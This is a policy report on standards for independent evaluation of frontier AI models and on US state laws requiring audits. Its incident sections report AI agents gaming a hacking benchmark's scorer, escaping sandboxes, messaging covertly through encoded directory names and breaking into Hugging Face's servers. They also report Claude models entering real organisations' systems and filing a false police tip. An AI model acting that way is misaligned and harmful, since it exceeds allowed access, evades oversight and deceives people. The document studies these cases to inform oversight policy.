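# Independent Evaluation Standards for AI Models in US Policy

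## What is an independent evaluation of an AI model, and what would a standard for it settle?

In an independent evaluation of an AI model, an organisation that the developer does not control examines the model or the developer itself. Americans already rely on outside checks for cars, toys, new drugs and the accounts of public companies. AI safety claims, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), still rest entirely on tests that developers run themselves or buy from vendors they have picked. That slightly overstates the case, because government testers in the US and Britain have examined some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers fixed safety issues those tests found.

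People who favour independent evaluation of AI models can want quite different laws, because the term covers very different arrangements. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), lists current proposals including audits of particular uses of AI, private verifiers who certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses "third-party assessment" more narrowly and excludes regulatory compliance checks from its report on the subject.

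### The models and the companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its day. Legislators usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier models by capability, including any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Their definition corresponds more closely to danger, but a model can stop qualifying because competitors improve, even though it is no less able to do harm. With a computing threshold, a developer can calculate the total before anyone tests the model.

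A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A deployer puts a model to use. For example, a hospital that runs a purchased chatbot for its patients is a deployer, and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. Many developers are also deployers. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2615* (2025), a bill on voluntary guidelines for AI assurance, counts a company as a deployer even if it operates a system only for its own staff. But the FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else, so the bill needs separate language to cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

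The hospital's patients encounter a system, which combines a model with an interface, data feeds and safety filters. The British think tank RUSI (2026) points out that one model can be used in many systems with different risks. A test of one system therefore provides only limited information about another.

Most of the American debate concerns catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large property damage. Each law sets its own threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where a model helped with a biological weapon. A developer's frontier AI framework is its written rules for assessing and reducing such risks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025 (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety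 frameworks*).

### First, second and third parties

The terms "first party," "second party" and "third party" come from product testing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a government primer, takes them from the international standard on the subject. A first party supplies what is being evaluated, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of both. A developer's own safety team therefore conducts a first-party evaluation when it tests a model, a bank trying out the model before buying it conducts a second-party evaluation, and a research institute with no stake in the sale conducts a third-party evaluation. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* puts government in a separate category because of its role in regulation.

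In AI policy, "third-party evaluation" is a loose term for any examination by an organisation the developer does not control, including government testers. Such an evaluator can be a separate company and still depend on the developer for most of its income, or have helped to design the safeguards it inspects. S. 2615 therefore requires a "nonaffiliated third party" to have no common ownership or shared employees with the developer, and to have demonstrable financial independence and relevant expertise.

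### One developer, three examinations

Suppose a fictional company, Tern Labs, has trained a frontier model and published a framework that makes three promises. Before a release, staff will test the model on 200 multiple-choice virology questions, and the company will not release the model if it scores above 80 per cent. A filter will block requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and staff will test it on 100 such requests. A named executive will review both results and sign.

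A compliance audit checks whether Tern does what its framework says. The auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff, and finds that the model scored 71 per cent, the filter stopped 99 of the 100 requests, and the executive signed two days before the release. Tern passes, but the auditor's task did not include judging whether 80 per cent was a sensible threshold.

An adequacy assessment answers that question by judging whether the framework and safeguards, if Tern follows them faithfully, reduce the risk enough. Tern fails this assessment even though it kept all its promises. The assessor objects that multiple-choice questions mostly measure recall, whereas an amateur trying to grow a virus needs help when a laboratory step goes wrong. The framework also gives no reason for its 80 per cent threshold, and no promise covers the months when Tern's own engineers use the model before its public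 release.

Model testing means running the model itself to measure its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Outside testers write 100 requests of their own, reword the ones Tern's filter stops, switch languages, and get dangerous help with 31 of them. The primer defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object, which does not include declaring the object good enough, so somebody has to set a limit to decide whether 31 is a failure. Tern fails this test too if the limit is one in 100.

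A company could also fail the audit with a harmless model if it skipped its own sign-off. Testing also cannot replace the other two activities. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole organisation. Some harm, such as theft of a model or misuse by insiders, can occur before any outside user uses it.

Sources classify independent evaluations in slightly different ways. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. They use "review" for voluntary checks and "audit" for more formal work that is often legally required. The FRONTIER Act also separates compliance from adequacy, but assigns them to different examiners, and only the examiner who judges adequacy needs a government licence. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the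 federal government define adequacy in minimum standards and independent evaluators verify that developers meet them, which would shift much of the difficult judgment from evaluators to the government.

Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* draws another distinction that cuts across these, between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done both, generating facts when it tested models for dangerous capabilities and analysing evidence when it reviewed a risk report that the developer Anthropic had written about its own models. Buck thinks the skills differ so much that it is not obvious one organisation should do both, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, combine them. That paper calls for auditors who both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems, but it allows for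 consortia and subcontractors where one organisation lacks the range, so the disagreement is partly about staffing. But a law that requires "an audit" without saying which kind of work it means could result in a careful review of documents when its drafters expected experiments.

### The chain behind a safety mark

Engineers and trade officials use the term "conformity assessment" for the general practice of showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Somebody writes the requirements, somebody vouches for the evaluators, the evaluators then examine the product, and somebody else relies on the result.

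One example is the certification of electrical equipment for American workplaces, which independent laboratories carry out under a scheme that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run since 1988. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* describes how it works. Private bodies such as ASTM, rather than OSHA, publish the test standards, and OSHA decides which ones are appropriate. A laboratory that wants to certify products applies to OSHA, which generally inspects its premises, publishes a preliminary finding, takes comments for 30 days and then decides whether to recognize it. The laboratory must be completely independent of the makers, the sellers and the employers who use the equipment. OSHA audits it regularly, and the laboratory must renew its recognition every five years.

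A manufacturer takes, say, an industrial heater to one of these laboratories. If the heater meets the standard, the laboratory lets the manufacturer put a certification mark on it and keeps inspecting production. An employer who buys the heater can generally rely on the mark. OSHA inspectors look for it on site visits and can penalise an employer whose equipment lacks a required approval. The law puts no duty on manufacturers, who pay for certification because their customers need it.

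An evaluation is only as good as the standard it applies. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but ignores its heating element cannot provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however honest the laboratory. Tern's framework had the same defect. Carnahan and Phelps also prefer standards that specify performance (this pipe must withstand a given pressure) to those that dictate design (this pipe must be copper of a given gauge), since performance standards leave engineers free to innovate. That preference is harder to act on for AI, because a performance standard needs a trustworthy measurement. A gauge can measure pressure reliably, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

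The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, is responsible by law for coordinating standards and conformity assessment across federal, state and local government, as NIST's *Conformity assessment* explains. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and develops guidance on testing.

Coordinating standards gives NIST limited control over their content. In 2025 it outlined a first draft of an international standard on AI testing, but expected to have no more say over the final text than a typical contributor once a standards body took over the draft. The outline avoids prescribing particular test methods because they are changing too fast.

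Some proposals would have the same organization write the technical criteria and assess companies against them. An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private evaluator that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI models or developers. In the version that the non-profit Fathom promotes in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, government sets the safety goals, and the IVOs work out the technical criteria and certify companies against them. Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested products from batteries to smoke alarms, as a precedent. It argues that experts can revise criteria faster than legislatures can. But because IVOs would certify companies against criteria they wrote themselves, more would depend on whoever approves the IVOs.

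### Standards, rules and permissions

People in this debate often use five words interchangeably, but the words refer to documents that differ in who issues them and whether anyone has to obey them.

| Term | What it is | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | An agreed document that sets requirements or methods for repeated use | A recognised standards body, by consensus | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
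| Guidance | Advice on good practice | An agency, trade body or expert group | None of its own |
| Regulation | A rule made under a statute | A government agency | Binding |
| Certificate | A statement that something meets stated requirements | An independent evaluator | Evidence, to which a law may attach benefits |
| Licence | Permission to do something | A government | The activity is unlawful without it |

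By this table, the "minimum federal standards" in ARI's plan would be regulations, while the documents NIST would write under S. 2615 would be guidance. Accreditation is related to the certificate, but it is a formal finding that the evaluator is competent and impartial. *A. 11636*, a bill in the New York State Assembly, would have a state office accredit the verifiers of AI companies and revoke accreditation when it saw cause. When a law accepts work only from accredited evaluators, accreditation is nearly the same as a licence.

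### What a standard has to specify

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would profit from stricter terms, but the objection is sound, and it applies to more than the evaluator's credentials. Homewood and colleagues pose six practical questions about compliance reviews alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists seven about evaluators who work inside a company. A standard for independent evaluation in general has to answer eight questions.

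1. What is the object? It may be a model, a system built on the model, or the company. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, GovAI finds, though much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern them internally.
2. When does the evaluation take place? It can follow a calendar, or an event such as a release or an accident. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.
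3. What is the criterion? Tern's auditor used Tern's own promises. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy test asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a far more open question.
4. What is the method? Tern's filter stopped 99 requests in 100 when Tern chose the requests, and 69 when outsiders did.
5. Who may evaluate? Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, specialist AI evaluators, consultancies, security auditors and law firms. A firm well able to audit Tern's paperwork might have no idea how to attack its filter.
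6. Who pays, and on what terms? The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment that depends on the findings. The Federation of American Scientists would go further and have a neutral clearinghouse assign auditors to companies.
7. What access does the evaluator get? The possibilities run from organisation charts and published policies, through internal reports and staff interviews, to codebases and monitoring systems.
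8. What is the consequence of a bad result? It might delay a release, trigger a duty to publish, or do nothing. In the least demanding option that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces that a review took place and carries on as planned.

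## Why do policymakers want outside evaluators, and why standards for them?

The case for outside evaluators holds even if developers are honest. A developer's staff trained the model, hold the records of how it behaved in tests, and can run it with its safeguards switched off, so they know more about it than anyone else. But the company also earns money by releasing the model, and it chooses which tests to run, when to stop and which results to publish. Readers of those results cannot tell whether the model passed a hard test or an easy one, and will not hear about tests the company decided against. For example, readers of the fictional Tern Labs' own figures would not know how often outsiders could get past its filter.

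Few outsiders could repeat the work. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that the private sector has nearly 80 per cent of global AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into it. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential, such as security details. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement can examine that information and report a conclusion to everyone else.

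When outsiders test a model, the developer usually picks them. In September 2026 the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). A day later Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. METR is a capable evaluator, but a developer that chooses its evaluators can also exclude others.

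The industry accepts part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise, but only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, went a little further in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), concluding that outside audits and adversarial testing may be necessary for the riskiest systems. It also noted that evaluators can check only the internal assessments that a developer makes available.

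### Promises, a veto and a wave of proposals

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that independent experts would do part of the security testing of their systems before release. Each company could still choose its experts and set the terms of their work.

The next year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026, to check their compliance with the bill's safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He objected more to which models the bill covered than to its audit requirement, and interest in audits continued after the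 veto.

By 2026 the idea of outside evaluation had spread widely. CDT counts state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans among that year's proposals. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) predicted that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. By August, lawmakers in the states and in Congress were proposing third-party auditors for advanced models, according to *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026). The White House accord followed in September. Several of these proposals came before the public knew of the year's most serious incident, but that incident and the disclosures after it provided much better evidence for outside evaluation.

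### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, the agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof.

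OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out of their sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had one opening, a service called Artifactory from which agents could install software packages. On 8 July agents began leaving one another messages there, encoded in directory names, and they used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed publicly online and shared them. By the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

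OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve as set. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. These agents looked for ways to cheat instead. They soon learned how to generate correct flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

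OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents knocked out Artifactory, but the people who led the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The alert that started the investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion by an AI agent.

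The outside researchers improved the public account of the incident. In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that reason for breaking in. METR's questions also led OpenAI to share more evidence. The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

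But OpenAI let the researchers study only events from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the earlier episodes in training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response to both. Their report therefore does not establish whether OpenAI mishandled the warning in May or whether its repairs are sufficient. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

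Preventing the break-in would have been harder for an outside evaluator than explaining it. Testing before public release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. A compliance audit would have helped only if OpenAI had promised to monitor such tests. An adequacy assessment had the best chance, because asking which tests ran without monitors would have exposed a serious weakness, even if the assessor knew of no flaws in Artifactory. An evaluator working inside the company might also have heard about the May warning. One who visited once a year would probably have missed it, and could not have intervened in the three days between the first new messages and the breach.

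### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each case the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude was online. In one case the model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

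An outside company, Irregular, had built these test environments. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the open connection until the search in July. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem. So involving a third party did not provide protection here. Irregular's job was to test Claude, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking the test environments themselves.

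Preparing for an independent review proved more useful. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. METR had not yet examined these transcripts; Anthropic found them because it had to hand over a complete set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

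On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further group of less severe cases, some on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

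In one of them, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

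Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before it notified them, so a law requiring companies to report incidents promptly could have shortened only the last nine. Shortening the first 72 would have required better monitoring. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

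An outsider who reviewed the test plan might have noticed that it allowed form submissions, or asked how soon anyone would read the logs. Outside testers could also have examined Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale, but they would have needed to test for the right behavior. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon doesn't show whether it will invent a witness statement. The false tip also falls far below lawmakers' thresholds for catastrophic risk, so an evaluator working only to those thresholds would have had no reason to look for such behavior.

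After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Both companies had records of the misbehaviour long before they understood them, a weakness that these steps would have addressed.

### Outside review without standards

A requirement to hire an evaluator would not by itself produce useful information, partly because honest evaluators can get very different results from the same model. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Suppose one evaluator tests the bare model and another tests the product. Even if both report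 their figures accurately, a legislator who compares them will conclude that one model is a hundred times safer than the other. A standard could require evaluators to state which configuration they tested, or to test both.

Scope causes a similar problem. METR disclosed which dates it covered, which questions it left aside and that there were redactions, so a careful reader knows how far its conclusions extend. It did so by choice, under terms it had agreed with OpenAI. Another evaluator might agree to disclose less, and the developer could then advertise an "independent investigation" that had skipped the most awkward events. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. Its example is New York City's law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers'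 behaviour much.

CDT also fears that assessments could protect AI companies more than they protect people. The fear is reasonable because a favourable report is valuable to a company even if the work behind it was poor. Tern, whose filter was easy to get past, could still show its clean compliance audit to a worried customer or, after an accident, present it in court as evidence of care. The public would then be worse off than with no audit, because people who might have asked harder questions would believe somebody already had.

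Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop also called for standardised evaluation practices, legal protections for third-party evaluations and better terminology, according to Princeton CITP's summary. As the request for legal protections shows, standards can bind developers as well as evaluators. Even an evaluator with excellent methods can do little if the developer is free to refuse access or threaten to sue.

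### The objections

The most common objection is cost. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits in its investigation at OpenAI, where three researchers spent six days on site. That is a large amount for a non-profit, though not for OpenAI. METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepted the credits for free from the company it was investigating, which leads to the separate dispute about who should pay evaluators. Hatheway proposes to cover the cost with philanthropy and government money, some of it diverted from existing technology subsidies. This would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but taxpayers and donors would be paying to check some of the world's richest companies.

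Critics also argue that outside scrutiny will slow innovation. Hatheway replies that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and cites a global survey in which 54 per cent of respondents were wary of AI. The survey does not show that independent evaluation would make those people less wary. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence against the critics, because it shows that inadequate checks can also slow a company down. In late August OpenAI still had its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on hold while it repaired its safeguards, and it reported significant costs and delays to its research.

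A more serious objection is that outside evaluation can put secrets and security at risk. Evaluators may need to see unreleased models, training methods and descriptions of weaknesses, all of which a competitor or a hostile government would like to have. METR's work at OpenAI suggests that companies can manage this risk by separating what evaluators see from what they publish. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the researchers, but let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Capability tests also often run models without their usual safeguards, so a badly secured test can itself cause harm, as the environments that Irregular built for Anthropic did. The British AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now wants evaluation vendors to meet the same monitoring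 and security requirements as its own test systems. A standard for evaluators should include that requirement, even though it will make evaluation more expensive.

Others object that the science is too immature to standardise, and the investigation of the July incident gives them good evidence. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deceptive. ExploitGym, the benchmark at the centre of the incident, contained many impossible exercises. These problems are strong reasons not to write today's test methods into law, but weaker reasons to rely on developers' own tests, which use the same immature science with less scrutiny. Lawmakers could also begin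 with rules that need no scientific breakthrough, such as requiring evaluators to disclose their scope, access and any redactions.

The last objection is that mandatory evaluation would entrench the largest companies. Much of the cost of an evaluation is the same whatever the developer's income, so it is a greater burden for a newcomer than for OpenAI or Google. Computing thresholds partly address this by exempting small developers, but a young company that has just crossed the threshold must satisfy the same evaluators as its established rivals. Public funding for evaluations would help such a company more. Large companies can gain a further advantage if they help to write the rules. Hatheway raised a similar objection when the White House considered a working group of officials and industry executives to plan the vetting of new models, arguing that a process designed with the companies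 under review would not be independent.

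## What do state and local laws already require?

Three states had passed laws on frontier models by December 2026. Only Illinois requires developers to hire an outside examiner, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. California has also passed two laws that regulate evaluators, but neither requires developers to hire one. The Massachusetts Senate has approved a stricter proposal than any of these laws, but it will lapse if the state's House does not agree to it by 5 January 2027.

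### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million if they break it.

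The framework must explain the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise to what extent outside evaluators took part in the assessment. A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The enacted law lacks that clause, so California can fine a company for breaking its promises but has no independent examiner to find out whether it did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before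 legislators commit to stricter rules. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check the claims. But the report concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, which suggests that government checking is so far the weaker part of this approach.

As amended in 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It does not require an outside audit either.

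### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 follows California's law but adds an audit requirement that California's lacks. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest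 in the other, but the developer may pay for the audit if the fee does not depend on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as in New York. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company the Act covers.

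This is a compliance audit, though a slightly harder one than Tern Labs passed in the earlier example. The Act lists ten subjects that every framework must address, and one is the risk from a company's internal use of its own models, including models that get around oversight. Tern's framework had nothing on internal use, so an Illinois auditor would have to report the gap. Tern could then close it with a weak paragraph, because the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the precautions are good enough. Another rule, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, might lead the auditor to consider the danger itself, since checking a claim that a model is safe requires some view of how dangerous it is. But that rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest company with poor tests would not violate it.

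A compliance audit also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment such as "we will apply appropriate monitoring" is harder to break, and harder to check, than "we will monitor all internal cybersecurity tests." The New York State Assembly's bill A. 11636 would partly correct this. Like the Illinois law, it would require an annual outside check of compliance with the framework, but the verifier would also have to identify where the framework is too unclear to assess. The verifier would examine whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about risk contradicted the findings. It would then publish a summary, whereas the Illinois law leaves publication of the audit report to the developer.

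A. 11636 has made little progress. Its sponsor introduced it on 29 July 2026, and it went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology. The legislature's two-year term ends in December, so supporters will probably have to introduce it again in January. If it passed, developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029 and would then have to use state-accredited ones.

Illinois bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The state will accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting regime in place of its own law, but only if that regime also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Congress could still preempt the whole Act.

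### California regulates the auditors first

The California legislature has considered audit requirements for AI many times, but as of July 2026 it had not enacted any independent audit requirement, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The analysis lists audit requirements that legislators removed from SB 53 and from bills on health care software and companion chatbots. It also lists another chatbot bill, which Newsom vetoed after its audit requirement had been removed.

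The analysis takes its explanation from a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups complained that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures, no rules of conduct and too few resources for complex work. The complaint was largely accurate, though companies that want to avoid audits have an obvious interest in making it. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards apply and how auditors are held accountable.

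California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO to develop or deploy AI in the state. An IVO could carry out an adequacy assessment or test a model only if a customer requested it.

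The bill shrank considerably before it reached the governor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions, including one that would have given developers of certified models some protection in court. The version the Assembly committee examined in July would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards that covered, among other things, whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for every field that uses AI, including health care, finance and transport. The final law has no commission. California will decide who is qualified to evaluate AI models, but the law sets no safety standards of its own for them to use.

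AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so the registry extends well beyond frontier models. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify, but a laboratory that only tests models for dangerous capabilities apparently would not need to register.

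AB 1405 will also require registered auditors in California to disclose the scope of the audit, anything within that scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. METR voluntarily disclosed the limits of its investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face. Auditors in California will give their reports to the company they audit, but the law does not require the company to publish them.

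OpenAI would have preferred a federal requirement but described the two laws as a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reported. Miranda Bogen of CDT told the same outlet that she expects them to be the first stage of a system that requires more audits. If she is right, the timing is awkward, because Illinois developers will need auditors in January 2028, just as California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before the state's registry starts operating.

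### The Massachusetts plan

Among these states' provisions, only those in Massachusetts would require an adequacy assessment. They form Section 164 of S.3228, the Senate's version of an economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), a floor amendment, sets out the detailed terms, and its main requirements match press accounts of what the Senate passed.

The amendment would give large frontier developers three recurring duties. They would hire an outsider every year to audit their compliance, a requirement copied almost word for word from the Illinois Act. At least every 180 days, they would publish a risk report on their released models and on any internal model that is materially more capable than those. The report would have to explain the company's evidence well enough for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. At least every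 120 days, they would have one or more independent evaluators make their own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk.

The evaluators would consider the models' capabilities, how someone might cause harm with them, and the company's safeguards. They would also assess how far the models can automate AI research, which Ziosi and her co-authors say California has yet to address. They would then review the company's latest risk report, including its redactions, and state whether they disagreed with its conclusions. Within 30 days of delivering their own report, they would publish a version of it themselves.

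Tern would fail the adequacy assessment if the evaluator tried to beat its filter, which outsiders can beat 31 times in 100. The amendment requires the assessment and gives evaluators access to the company's most capable models and the right to ask questions, but it does not list any tests they must run. A cautious evaluator could, it seems, reach a judgment mostly from documents.

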